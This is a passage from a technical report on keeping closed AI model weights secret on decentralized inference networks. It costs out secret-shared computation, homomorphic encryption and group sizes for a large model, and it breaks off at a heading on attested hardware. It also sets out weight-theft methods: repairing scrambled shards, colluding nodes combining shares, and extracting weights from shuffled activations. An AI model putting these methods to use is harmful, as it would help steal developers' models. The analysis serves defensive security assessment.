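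The number of broken boundaries also matters. The Llama model has 16 layers, and the test broke all 15 boundaries between them. GLM-5.2 on six nodes would have only five broken boundaries, with 13 intact layers on either side of each. Long and colleagues found that with only a few mismatches, the best training settings were closer to those for fine-tuning an existing model than for training a new one, but they reported how much training the repair took only for many mismatches. A thief could also leave the stolen layers unchanged and train only the five bridge matrices, which have about 189 million entries in total, or 0.03% of the model's parameters. The 60% figure is therefore evidence about one repair method on one small model, and a more efficient method could make it irrelevant.

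Researchers have broken related schemes meant to protect models on customers' own devices. These schemes disguise the weights before handing them to an untrusted graphics chip, and a small protected processor undoes the disguise in the results. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that broke three such schemes, all of which had appeared at leading conferences. The attack compares copies of the weights recorded under different disguises, then uses a little extra training to repair the remaining errors. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports another break of one of the three, ArrowCloak. Because the protected processor is slow, these schemes use lighter disguises than Pluralis does, such as reordering and rescaling columns. Zhou and Li's team could also start from the public model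 that the secret one was based on, which a thief of a frontier model would usually lack. But their threat model includes an attacker who records the weights again after every change of disguise, and a node operator can do the same.

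## Computing on secret-shared weights

Secret-shared inference gives the nodes only random-looking numbers, whereas readable shards give every operator some working weights, and even scrambled shards may be repairable. PUMA, a research system, runs language models this way on three servers.

### Adding and multiplying on three nodes

The developer splits each weight into three shares that add up to it, and the user's device splits the prompt in the same way. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 100 again (PUMA usually wraps at 2⁶⁴), and the nodes must multiply a weight of 7 by an activation of 4.

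| | Share 0 | Share 1 | Share 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 20 | 35 | 52 | 107, which wraps to 7 |
| Activation | 10 | 33 | 61 | 104, which wraps to 4 |

Node A holds shares 0 and 1 of every number, node B holds shares 1 and 2, and node C holds shares 2 and 0. Each node lacks one share, which could be anything from 0 to 99, so the weight could be too, and no amount of computing power will narrow it down. Any two nodes together have all three shares, which is why cryptographers call this a 2-out-of-3 scheme.

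The nodes can add without exchanging messages. They add matching shares to get 30, 68 and 13 (113 wraps to 13). These total 111, which wraps to 11.

Multiplying is harder, because (20 + 35 + 52) × (10 + 33 + 61) expands into nine products, and no node holds all the numbers. But for each product, at least one node has both of the shares it needs, so the nodes can divide up the work:

- A computes 20×10 + 35×10 + 20×33 = 1,210, which wraps to 10.
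- B computes 35×33 + 52×33 + 35×61 = 5,006, which wraps to 6.
- C computes 52×61 + 20×61 + 52×10 = 4,912, which wraps to 12.

The results add up to 28, which is 7 × 4. Each node now has one share of the answer and needs a second before the next step. If A sent C its 10 directly, C could combine it with the shares it already holds and learn something about the ones it lacks. To prevent this, the nodes first add random masks that sum to zero, such as 45, 70 and 85 (200 wraps to 0). The shares become 55, 76 and 97, which still give 28, and each node sends its new share to one neighbour. The nodes generate the masks from random seeds they agreed on earlier, so masking requires no extra messages.

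Most of a language model's work is multiplying and adding, and the nodes can add up many products before sending anything. One of GLM-5.2's expert matrices turns 6,144 numbers into 2,048. This takes 12.6 million multiplications, but each node sends only 2,048 numbers.

### Rounding, activation functions and softmax

These protocols work with whole numbers, so they have to scale up fractions. With two decimal places, 1.50 becomes 150 and 2.00 becomes 200. Multiplying those gives 30,000, but the correct product, 3.00, should be represented as 300, so the nodes must divide by 100 after multiplying.

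The nodes can't simply divide their own shares. Suppose totals wrap around at 100, and the hidden value 40 is split into shares of 70, 50 and 20, which add up to 140. Dividing each share by 10 gives 7, 5 and 2, which total 14 instead of 4. The extra 10 comes from the 100 that should have been removed by wrapping. To correct this, the nodes have to work out how many times the total wrapped, without revealing that number. Some systems skip the correction and let each node round its own shares, but *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers have since shown this shortcut to be insecure.

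Comparisons are difficult for the same reason. Whether a hidden number is negative depends on all its shares together, so the nodes need several rounds of messages to find out, and they must wait for one another in each round. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that takes 18 rounds and also resists a cheating node. An earlier system needed 1.6 times as many rounds.

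Between matrix multiplications, language models apply an activation function to each number, which can require comparisons. For a common one called SiLU, PUMA uses 0 for inputs below −8, the input itself above 4, and one of two polynomials in between. An ordinary program would check which range the input falls in and evaluate only that formula. PUMA's nodes mustn't learn the range, so they evaluate all the formulas, multiply the right result by a hidden 1 and the others by a hidden 0, and add the products.

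Softmax takes even more steps. The model uses it to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token, by turning a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. For a score x, the fraction is

e^(x − m) / (sum of e^(x′ − m) over all scores x′),

where m is the highest score. Finding m takes a series of comparisons. PUMA then approximates eˣ as (1 + x/32)³², which it can compute by squaring five times in a row. For x = −1 this gives 0.362, close to the true 0.368. Finally, the nodes compute one divided by the sum and multiply each term by it. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the nodes can't do them all in one round.

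*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a matrix multiplication typically takes two rounds of communication, while softmax and the activation functions take dozens. It cites estimates that these functions account for 75–90% of the communication.

One shortcut is to show a single party the activations in a random order, so that it can apply these functions with ordinary arithmetic. This is dangerous for a closed model, because anyone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights. Li and colleagues found a way to match up activations that had been shuffled differently, and recovered close copies of the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1 in queries. When a secret-shared inference scheme is claimed to be unusually fast, it is worth checking whether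 any party sees activations, even shuffled ones.

### Two nodes and a dealer

With only two nodes and one share each, some of the products in a multiplication need a share from each node. A dealer can solve this by picking random numbers a and b in advance, computing c = ab, and giving each node a share of each number. Cryptographers call the three numbers a Beaver triple.

Suppose the nodes want to multiply x = 7 by y = 4, and the dealer chose a = 30 and b = 9, so c = 270. (Wraparound doesn't affect the method, so this example leaves it out.) As *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, the nodes compute x − a and y − b on their shares. They then reveal the results to each other, −23 and −5. These differences disclose nothing about 7 and 4, because a and b are random. The product is

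xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 270 − 207 − 150 + 115 = 28.

The nodes hold a, b and c only as shares, but the formula multiplies them only by numbers that both nodes know, so each node can do this alone. Each triple must be used only once, because if the nodes masked two weights with the same a, the revealed numbers would expose the difference between the weights.

Function secret sharing applies a similar idea to comparisons. It splits a function g into two functions that add up to g for every input, neither of which reveals g alone. For example, suppose the arithmetic wraps at 10 and two nodes want to know whether a hidden number is at least 5. The number is 3 and the dealer's mask is 4, so the nodes reveal the sum, 7. The dealer has already made a table of the answers for all ten masked values and split each entry into two shares, one for each node. For entry 7, one node's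 share might be 6 and the other's 4. These add up to 10, which wraps to 0, meaning "no". Neither node knows the answer, but both can use their shares in the next step.

Real systems compress the table into a much shorter key. The comparison then takes little more than one exchange of messages. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduces each activation function to at most two such lookups plus some multiplications.

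The dealer has to be trustworthy. The nodes know x − a and the dealer knows a, so a dealer working with either node can recover every weight. The developer is a natural choice for dealer, since it already knows the weights. But it would have to generate and send gigabytes of new random material for every answer, even for small models.

### Which systems hide the weights

Researchers describe many systems as "private" or "secure" inference, but only some would protect a closed model. PUMA and Mosformer hide both the weights and the prompts from all three servers. In PUMA, the servers send their shares of the answer to the user, whose device adds them up.

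Sigma is for a company that runs its own model and a customer who wants to keep the prompt private from that company. It hides the weights from the customer, but the company's own machine can read them. If an outside operator took over that machine's role, the operator could read them too. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for mixture-of-experts models.

FuseFSS runs on two servers that don't belong to the user, which is closer to a decentralized network. But Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default. Their method can also work with secret-shared weights, so a developer would have to check which version a proposal uses.

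Two other recent systems protect only prompts. In Maverick, by Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), the user's device adds a mask to each list of activations, and the server multiplies the masked list by the weights, which it can read. The device then removes the effect of the mask and computes softmax and the other difficult functions itself. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, split the work between two servers, neither of which learns the query. Their system is 11 to 14 times as fast as Sigma, but it is for models whose weights anyone can download, so someone proposing to host a closed model can't rely on that speed.

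Merbaum and colleagues compare Maverick with MOSAIC, which does hide the model from the untrusted graphics cards that do most of the multiplication. But MOSAIC needs a trusted graphics card to direct them, such as one inside attested hardware. On a stranger's machine, its security would depend on the attested hardware.

Even a system that hides all the weights reveals the model's architecture. The nodes have to know how many layers there are, how large the matrices are and which functions come between them. Some developers keep these details secret, and knowing them would help a thief who later obtained the weights.

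### Encrypting the weights instead

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without the key and get an encrypted result. Usually, the user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, while the server applies unencrypted weights. *CipherGenome* (2026) does this with a model that analyses genomes. The prompts stay secret even if all the servers collude, but the weights are public.

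If the developer encrypted the weights as well, the server would have to multiply encrypted numbers together, which takes more computation than multiplying encrypted numbers by readable ones. SecMoE already does this for the one expert it selects in a layer. Merbaum and colleagues warn that fully homomorphic encryption can require orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary inference.

The developer would also have to decide who holds the decryption key. It can't be the user, because an operator could sign up as a customer and decrypt the weights. If the developer keeps the key, no coalition of operators can read the weights, which is stronger protection than secret sharing provides. But the developer would have to decrypt every answer and check that it doesn't contain weights, since a dishonest node could send back encrypted weights instead of an answer. Splitting the key among several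 nodes would avoid sending every answer to the developer, but security would again depend on those nodes not colluding.

### The load on each node

Secret shares take up far more memory than ordinary weights. Engineers can compress a readable weight to 4 bits because 16 possible values are usually enough. A share must be able to take any value in the system's arithmetic range, or it would reveal something about the weight. Cheng and colleagues explain that these systems typically use 64-bit arithmetic because large matrix multiplications would overflow a smaller range, causing errors or leaks.

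For GLM-5.2, one 64-bit share of each of the 744 billion weights takes about 6 TB. PUMA gives each node two shares of every weight, or about 12 TB, compared with 372 GB for the whole readable model at 4 bits. Each node would need the memory of at least 24 of the largest Macs on Darkbloom's list, or about 500 gaming cards with 24 GB each.

The network could reduce the storage each node needs in two ways. Two of the three shares can be random numbers generated from short seeds, so node A would need to store almost nothing, and B and C would need about 6 TB each. But the nodes would have to regenerate trillions of numbers whenever they used the weights. Alternatively, the network could split the layers among several groups. With three layers per group, GLM-5.2 would need 26 groups of three nodes, and each node would hold about 460 GB. That would just fit on one of the largest Macs, but the network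 would need 78 of them to run one copy of the model.

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it normally saves work by running only a few experts in each layer. Nodes that know which experts a token uses learn something about the user's text. The simplest way to hide the choice is to run every expert and discard the unwanted results. All 744 billion parameters would then be active instead of 40 billion, requiring up to about 18 times as many multiplications.

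SecMoE avoids most of this work by selecting an expert in encrypted form and running only that one. The selection takes little computation because SecMoE's server can read the weights. With secret-shared weights, the nodes would have to multiply every weight by a hidden 0 or 1, which is about as much work as running all the experts on one token. A developer that cares only about protecting the weights could avoid this by letting the nodes see which experts each token uses. Users would lose some privacy, and an operator who was also a customer might learn something about the small part of the model that chooses the experts.

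Working with shares also adds to the load. Even if a PUMA node groups its products efficiently, it needs two multiplications per weight. With every expert running, each node does about 1.5 trillion multiplications per token. Running the entire readable model takes 40 billion. The multiplications on shares are also 64-bit, while AI chips get most of their speed from working with 16 bits or fewer.

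### Who could combine the shares

PUMA assumes that three rival cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run the servers. It also assumes that all three follow the protocol and that no two combine their shares. This is plausible for companies with so much to lose. The arrangement would even protect a developer better than an ordinary cloud contract, because a disloyal executive at one company could copy everything there without being able to read any of it.

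On a permissionless network, one person could secretly own two of the three nodes, or two separate operators could agree to share a stolen model. *PraxiMLP* (2025), which uses a similar scheme, notes that any two parties together hold all three shares. They could therefore recover the weights by copying the shares and adding them up. The network would struggle to deter this by threatening to confiscate deposits, because they can do it outside the network, where nobody can see it. They could also do it years later if they kept their copies.

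Suppose the network picks groups of three at random and an attacker controls a fraction p of the nodes. The attacker captures a group by getting at least two of its three places, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

An attacker who controls 5% of the nodes has a 0.7% chance of capturing any one draw. After 1,000 draws, the chance of at least one capture is 1 − (1 − 0.00725)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%.

A network could avoid redrawing its groups often, and frequent changes would be impractical anyway because a new node would need more than a day to download 12 TB at one gigabit per second. But a popular model would need many groups running at once, and each new group drawn would give the attacker another chance. If the network set up 1,000 groups to meet demand, the attacker would probably have the model on the first day.

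Splitting the layers among 26 groups makes the attack harder, since capturing one group reveals only three layers. But the attacker can collect the other layers separately, as with readable shards. After 1,000 draws for each of the 26 sets of layers, the attacker has about a 98% chance of having them all.

### Larger groups

The obvious defence is to require more parties to collude. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing protocols support at most four parties, and uses Shamir secret sharing to support larger groups.

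In its simplest form, this method hides a number as the height of a straight line at position 0. Suppose the secret is 7 and the developer picks a random slope of 3. The nodes at positions 1, 2 and 3 receive the line's heights there, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these numbers are enough to reconstruct the line and recover the 7. With wraparound arithmetic, a single node's number reveals nothing about the secret.

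Curves with more random terms take more points to reconstruct. A curve of degree 10 takes 11, so ten colluding nodes learn nothing. Multiplying two hidden numbers gives a curve of degree 20, and the nodes need 21 points to convert it back to degree 10. A group therefore needs at least 21 nodes to tolerate ten colluders, which means a majority must be honest.

A network can also give each node one share and use prepared triples, so that recovering the weights requires every node in a group to collude. The table shows the chance that an attacker captures at least one of 1,000 randomly chosen groups.

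| Group | Colluders needed | Attacker has 5% of nodes | Attacker has 20% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nodes, with the developer as dealer | 2 | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 nodes, as in PUMA | 2 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 nodes, with the developer as dealer | 6 | 0.002% | 6% |
| 21 nodes, with Shamir sharing | 11 | 0.0001% | 62% |

Larger groups would therefore protect well against an attacker with 5% of the nodes, but a wealthy attacker might buy more. In a network of 6,000 nodes, 20% is 1,200 machines, which would cost $12 million at $10,000 each. Machines with enough memory to hold the shares would cost far more than $10,000 each, which would make an attack more expensive, but honest operators would have to buy them too.

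The load on the network grows with the group's size. At 6 TB per node, a group of 21 needs about 125 TB for one copy of GLM-5.2. If the group needs every node, it also stops working as soon as one goes offline, which happens often on networks of home computers.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the load by packing several secrets into one curve. If a group of 21 packed five weights together, each node would need only 1.2 TB, but the group would be fully secure against only six colluders instead of ten. Seven could learn something about the weights, and that might be enough to work out the rest because a compressed weight has so few possible values. An attacker controlling 5% of the nodes would have about a 5% chance of getting seven places in at least one of 1,000 groups. Zhang and colleagues tested their protocol on image-recognition networks, which are much smaller than frontier language models.

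### Refreshing the shares

Attackers may also collect shares over time, for example by bribing node A's operator in January and node B's in June. To prevent this, the nodes can regularly refresh their shares by adding random numbers that sum to zero after wrapping. If the shares of the weight 7 are 20, 35 and 52, adding 60, 15 and 25 turns them into 80, 50 and 77. These total 207, which still wraps to 7. But an attacker who combines the old 20 with the new 50 and 77 gets 147, which wraps to 47.

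This works like the changing shards from Pluralis, but it is harder to undo. A thief can't repair mismatched shares by comparing activations, because the nodes never see them in readable form.

Refreshing works only if honest operators delete their old shares. If A and B both kept their January copies, an attacker could buy them in June and reconstruct every weight. Refreshing also doesn't help against operators who collude between refreshes, since their current shares can be combined.

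### Nodes that cheat

The calculations so far assume that nodes are semi-honest, or "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol even if their operators are trying to learn the weights. PUMA, Sigma and FuseFSS all make this assumption. A 2025 survey, *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, says that the assumption is common in the field and that existing systems are less resistant to parties who break the rules. It is poorly suited to anonymous operators, who can change the software on their machines. A cheating node could send wrong numbers to spoil the answers, or possibly to learn something about the hidden values from how the answers change.

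Mosformer protects against one cheating node out of three. It checks that the keys for its comparisons are correct, and it has the three nodes do overlapping work so they can catch a wrong result. Cheng and colleagues tested it on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

Larger groups need this protection too, but providing it has required a lot of communication. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier systems that resist cheating, the communication for functions such as softmax grows with the square of the number of parties. Going from three nodes to 21 would multiply it by 49. In SMASH, it grows in proportion to the number of parties, so the same change would multiply it by seven.

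These checks detect nodes that send wrong messages, but two operators in a PUMA-style group can send only correct messages and still combine their shares to reconstruct the weights.

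## Costing secret-shared inference over the internet

Secret-shared inference hides the weights, but the nodes have to keep exchanging messages throughout the calculation. The time to produce one token is roughly

time per token = computation + (number of exchanges × round trip) + (bytes sent ÷ bandwidth)

An exchange is a point where the nodes must wait for data from one another before continuing. Some exchanges need only a one-way message, so the formula can overstate the waiting time. Ma and colleagues use nearly the same formula to project how their system, FuseFSS, would run on slower networks.

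Computation takes up most of the time when the nodes share a building, because messages arrive almost at once. When the nodes are in different parts of a country, most of the time for a single request goes to waiting for round trips. Processing many requests together does not lengthen that wait, but the nodes must send much more data, and bandwidth becomes the limit.

### Tests inside a data center

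PUMA ran LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three cloud servers, each with 128 virtual processors and 1 TB of memory. The links between them carried 20 Gbit/s, with round trips of 0.15 ms. Given a prompt of eight tokens, PUMA took 200 seconds to produce one more token and sent 1.79 GB. At 20 Gbit/s that traffic takes 0.7 seconds, and several thousand round trips would add less than a second, so computation took nearly all of the time. On a 100 Mbit/s connection, the traffic alone would take 144 seconds.

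PUMA could send less data if it stored its results for earlier tokens, as ordinary inference does. It sent 0.91 GB for a four-token prompt and 3.86 GB when it produced two tokens from an eight-token prompt. Both figures come to about 0.23 GB per token processed, assuming PUMA reprocessed the whole text for the second new token. With stored results, each new token should need about 0.23 GB, which would take 18 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s.

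FuseFSS computes much faster because it uses graphics cards and prepares its comparisons in advance as one-use keys. Ma and colleagues gave each of the two parties a recent workstation card and measured one pass through each model:

| Model | Tokens processed together | Time | Traffic | One-use keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 128 | 0.04 s | 0.02 GB | 0.3 GB |
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.1 s | 0.9 GB | 14 GB |
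| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.1 s | 0.8 GB | 12 GB |
| BERT-large | 128 | 3.0 s | 2.4 GB | 37 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 5.1 s | 3.9 GB | 66 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 5.6 s | Not reported | 69 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 8.9 s | Not reported | 134 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 10.6 s | Not reported | 160 GB |

The times don't include generating and delivering the keys. At 100 Mbit/s, 69 GB of keys takes an hour and a half to arrive, and the nodes can use them for only one pass.

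The LLaMA-7B results fit a fixed 47 GB of keys plus about 1.4 GB for each token processed. The fixed part is close to the size of the model's weights stored as 64-bit numbers, so it probably consists mostly of random numbers that mask the weights. A network could in principle send that part once, because masking the same weight with the same random number again reveals nothing new. It would still have to send 1.4 GB of new keys for every token.

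These are small models by current standards. In their review, Zhou and colleagues found that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at the scale of BERT, a family of text-analysis models from 2018. They also say cryptographic inference remains orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

### Tests at a distance

Ma and colleagues also project FuseFSS's speed on what they call a wide-area network, with 400 MB/s of bandwidth and 4 ms round trips. That is more like a fast link between neighbouring cities than a connection between homes. BERT-base, which has only 110 million parameters, would take 9.9 seconds on this network, about nine times as long as on the test machine. With 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth and 50 ms round trips, their formula gives about 200 seconds.

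The same projections show how often the nodes have to exchange messages. Subtracting the time spent on computation and data transfer from the BERT-base total leaves time for about 1,116 round trips, or 93 for each of its 12 layers. The result for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, is also 93 per layer.

Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, compared methods at a more realistic distance, with round trips of 70 ms. They ran both parties on one machine and calculated the network delays from the messages they counted. For BERT-base and a single text of 128 tokens, they estimated:

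| Round trip and bandwidth | Without function secret sharing | With it, keys already delivered | With it, including keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms, 50 GB/s | 5.2 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 182 s | 33 s | 38 s |
| 70 ms, 1 GB/s | 186 s | 34 s | 55 s |
| 70 ms, 70 MB/s | 232 s | 47 s | 301 s |

At a round-trip time of 70 ms, increasing the bandwidth from 1 to 50 GB/s saves almost no time unless the keys have to be delivered too. The round-trip time matters far more: raising it from 0.02 to 70 ms at the same bandwidth adds 177 seconds without function secret sharing, equivalent to about 2,500 round trips, or 210 per layer. With function secret sharing, which Huang and colleagues tested using Sigma, it adds 32 seconds, or 38 round trips per layer. Ma and colleagues' projections imply 94 per layer for Sigma. The two figures presumably differ because the teams count exchanges differently.

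Huang and colleagues also estimated that homomorphic encryption would take 149 seconds at any distance, because the server does the computation alone. But the server in that test could read the weights.

Measurements on a real network show the same effect. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, ran ResNet-18, a small image-recognition model, on three rented Amazon servers. Inference took 6 seconds with all three servers at one Stockholm site, 7 seconds with them at separate sites in the Stockholm region, 44 seconds with them in London, Paris and Stockholm, and 310 seconds with them split between Seoul and Stockholm. In both long-distance cases, the extra time is about 1,200 times the slowest round trip (32 ms and 250 ms respectively). The servers were very basic, and better ones would reduce the original 6 seconds but do little about the 304 seconds added by the distance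 between Seoul and Stockholm.

### Scaling up to GLM-5.2

At 50 ms per round trip, even one round trip in each of GLM-5.2's 78 layers would take 3.9 seconds per token. The target of five tokens per second allows only 200 ms per token, or four round trips for the whole model.

Real protocols need many more. The table below gives the estimated time for one token with 50 ms round trips and 100 Mbit/s connections. In the faster case, the nodes use function secret sharing, already have their keys and can see which experts each token needs. In the slower case, the nodes don't use function secret sharing, and they run all the experts to hide which ones each token needs.

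| | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per layer | 38 | 210 |
| Computation | 27 s | 500 s |
| Waiting for round trips | 148 s | 819 s |
| Traffic | 0.2 GB, 17 s | 25 GB, 2,000 s |
| Total per token | About 3 minutes | About 56 minutes |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer would take between 27 hours and 19 days.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- A GLM-5.2 layer needs as many exchanges as a BERT layer. It probably needs more, because BERT doesn't have to choose experts.
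- Computation grows with the number of weights in use, starting from the 4.5 seconds or so that FuseFSS's results imply for a single LLaMA-7B token. More graphics cards would reduce it.
- Traffic grows with the number of values that go through activation functions. LLaMA-7B has about 350,000 of these per token. GLM-5.2 has about 1.4 million with nine experts running in each layer and 39 million with all 257. The slower case uses PUMA's traffic per value, and the faster one uses FuseFSS's for GPT-Neo, which is about a quarter as much.
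- The text is short. Softmax covers all the earlier tokens, so a long conversation would take more computation and more traffic.

The traffic figures are the least certain and could easily be several times too high or too low, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Even if computation took no time and bandwidth were unlimited, round trips alone would take 148 seconds per token in the faster case, over 700 times too long for chat. Shard, which gives its nodes readable weights, produces a token in about a thirtieth of a second.

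A permissionless network would also need larger groups and checks for cheating nodes. Neither case includes these, and they would add to these times. When Seo and colleagues ran a small image model with all the parties on one laptop, it took 0.5 seconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five.

### Money and energy

Huang and colleagues based their cost estimates on Amazon's prices, about $0.001 per second for a server with a graphics card and $0.02 per gigabyte transferred. They found that most of the cost of secret-shared inference comes from the amount of data transferred. With function secret sharing, most of that data is keys. A faster connection can increase the cost, because Amazon charges for the port as well as the data.

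They published only relative costs, but their prices allow a rough estimate for GLM-5.2. With nine experts running, PUMA's method would send about 0.9 GB per token, or $18,000 of traffic per million tokens. FuseFSS would send less while answering but would need about 5 GB of fresh keys per token, bringing the cost to over $100,000 per million tokens. Hiding the choice of experts would raise PUMA's figure to about $500,000. These amounts exclude the cost of servers.

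Home operators usually pay a flat monthly fee, so they might not pay for each gigabyte, but their connections would still limit how many tokens they could process. At 0.9 GB per token, a 100 Mbit/s line running all day could handle about 1,200 tokens.

Secret sharing uses less energy than these delays suggest, because the processors are idle much of the time. The version without function secret sharing used the least energy of the methods Huang and colleagues compared, and homomorphic encryption usually used the most. Idle machines still draw power, however, and for the smaller models up to nearly half of the energy was used while waiting for messages. These totals exclude the energy used by the wide-area network, which Huang and colleagues put at roughly 850 joules per gigabyte.

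### Batching and drafting

Batching processes many requests in the same pass, so they share the network delays. With 70 ms of latency and 50 GB/s of bandwidth, increasing the batch from one text to 128 let BERT-base process 51 times as many texts per second without function secret sharing. With function secret sharing, it processed 25 times as many, or about six times as many including the keys.

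Batching doesn't shorten any user's wait, and every extra request adds traffic. For GLM-5.2 in the faster case, sending the traffic for nine simultaneous requests over a 100 Mbit/s connection would already take longer than the round trips. Batching therefore helps most on fast links, where it could make good use of expensive machines.

Draft-and-verify decoding shortens the wait for each answer, and the user's own device could run the draft model. Red Hat AI's draft model would give 2.8 tokens per pass, which would cut the waiting in the faster case from 148 to 53 seconds per token. Cruder guesses help less. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) reports an average of only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per step when guessing from repeated word patterns instead of using a draft model, although it once reached seven on computer code. The system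 tested splits readable weights between a user's machine and a cloud server.

If the draft model guesses each token correctly with probability a, one pass produces at most 1/(1 − a) tokens on average, however many tokens are guessed, which is 4.5 tokens at 78%. Overlapping the passes, as Shard does, doesn't avoid this limit, because the text can't continue past a wrong guess until the correction arrives. Reaching five tokens per second in the faster case would take about 740 tokens per pass, so the draft model would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time. Anyone with a small model that good would have little reason to use the closed model. Wrong guesses also use up bandwidth and, in FuseFSS, keys.

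### Fewer exchanges and redesigned models

Better protocols have reduced computation more than the time spent waiting for messages to cross the network. FuseFSS runs BERT-base in 29% less time than Sigma on the same machine, but Ma and colleagues' projections imply that it needs almost as many exchanges, 1,116 compared with about 1,128. Each exchange takes longer over a long distance, so most of FuseFSS's advantage disappears when the machines are far apart.

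A technique called garbled circuits avoids most of the exchanges. One party turns the entire calculation into a scrambled circuit, which the other can evaluate without further communication, so only a few exchanges are needed however many layers the model has. But the circuit takes about 32 bytes for each basic logical operation, and an 8-bit multiplication takes roughly 100 of these operations. With 40 billion multiplications per token, GLM-5.2 would need a new circuit of about 130 TB for every token, which would take over a day to send at 10 Gbit/s.

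Developers could also change the model. *MPCACHE* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues) reduces the work by ignoring most of the earlier tokens when a model produces the next one. In tests on a local network, using PUMA's protocols and a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut the time for a generation step from 75.5 seconds to between 36 and 58 seconds. The model maintained its quality on some tasks, but its score on a task that involved finding the right passage in a long text fell from 32.5 to 19.8 when it ignored the most tokens.

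Another approach replaces each large weight matrix with two smaller ones whose product is close to the original. Tang, Wang and Annavaram (2026), in *LRD-MPC*, achieved speedups of up to 33% this way. Splitting a matrix reduces the number of multiplications but adds two exchanges between processors, one for the second multiplication and one for rounding its result, and these take longer when the processors are farther apart. For a BERT model, the added communication reduced an 11.4% saving to about 7%, until Tang and colleagues found ways to skip one rounding step and send messages during computation.

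A more radical redesign could replace softmax and the activation functions with simple polynomials, which would normally require retraining the model. Suppose each layer then had only about six matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. With one exchange for each multiplication and one for each rounding, GLM-5.2 would still need about 940 exchanges per token, which would take 47 seconds at 50 ms each. A model with fewer, wider layers would need fewer exchanges. But even with one exchange per layer, it could have at most four layers to produce five tokens per second at the same delay.

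### What faster links can and cannot fix

More bandwidth would solve much of the traffic problem. At 10 Gbit/s, sending 0.9 GB takes 0.7 seconds. Fibre connections of that speed already exist, and faster ones will probably get cheaper.

Round trips are harder to shorten because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip therefore takes at least 1 ms for every 100 km between the nodes. Tang and colleagues measured almost 35 ms between Southern California and Seattle, which are about 1,500 km apart. Even over a perfectly straight cable with no other delays, that round trip would take 15 ms, so replacing all the equipment along the route would make secret-shared inference only about twice as fast.

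The other option is to move the nodes closer together. To produce five tokens per second with 38 exchanges per layer, GLM-5.2 would need round trips of 0.07 ms. The nodes would have to be within 7 km of each other, even if computation and traffic took no time. With one exchange per layer, the limit would be about 250 km.

Three rival cloud companies could run the servers from data centers around the same city. At the 1.2 ms that Seo and colleagues measured between sites in the Stockholm region, the waiting in the faster case would fall to about 3.4 seconds per token. This is too slow for chat, but a protocol with far fewer exchanges might eventually make it usable. It would still not be a network of home computers. Huang and colleagues warn that it is difficult to guarantee that servers won't collude when they are all in one place or under one provider's control, so separate companies would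 have to run them at separate sites.

### Jobs that can wait

Some work doesn't need five tokens per second. A company might leave a job running overnight, or a hospital might send a few hundred confidential records and collect the results the next week. With small models this could already be feasible. By Huang and colleagues' estimates, on a link with 70 ms round trips and 1 GB/s of bandwidth, BERT-base would process 0.14 texts per second in batches of 128, including the preparation, or about 12,000 short texts a day.

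Long answers from a frontier model would be a problem even for overnight jobs, because batching doesn't speed up any single answer. In eight hours, round trips alone would limit each answer to between 35 and 195 tokens. Good drafting might raise the upper limit to about 500. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need 17 days in the faster case, or about six with good drafting.

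The method is better suited to jobs with long inputs and very short outputs, because a model can read a document in one pass and return a single token, such as a category or a yes or no. But the traffic grows with the length of the document. For 1,000 tokens, running GLM-5.2 with PUMA's method would send about 900 GB, even without hiding from the nodes which experts the model used. On a 10 Gbit/s link, this would take about 12 minutes and cost $18 at Amazon's price. On a 100 Mbit/s home connection, it would take 20 hours.

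FuseFSS would send only about 200 GB during the calculation, but would also need about 5 TB of keys. Batch work leaves the network few quiet periods in which to stockpile them. In Huang and colleagues' test of a small image model, function secret sharing handled about six queries per second while the stockpiled keys lasted and 0.4 after they ran out.

A few companies with fast connections could therefore use secret sharing to classify a modest number of valuable documents with a frontier model, if they had enough memory for the shares and the customer would pay at least several dollars per page.

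## Locking the weights inside attested hardware

Attested hardware avoids most of the delay of secret-shared inference, because each node decrypts the weights and runs the model normally. The decrypted weights stay in a protected area of the processor and graphics chip, called a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, Lee, António and Khan (2024) proposed this method for Atoma, a permissionless network, so that the owners of closed models could earn money there. They acknowledged that the hardware might have flaws but considered enclaves the best option until other techniques matured.

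### How the key reaches the node

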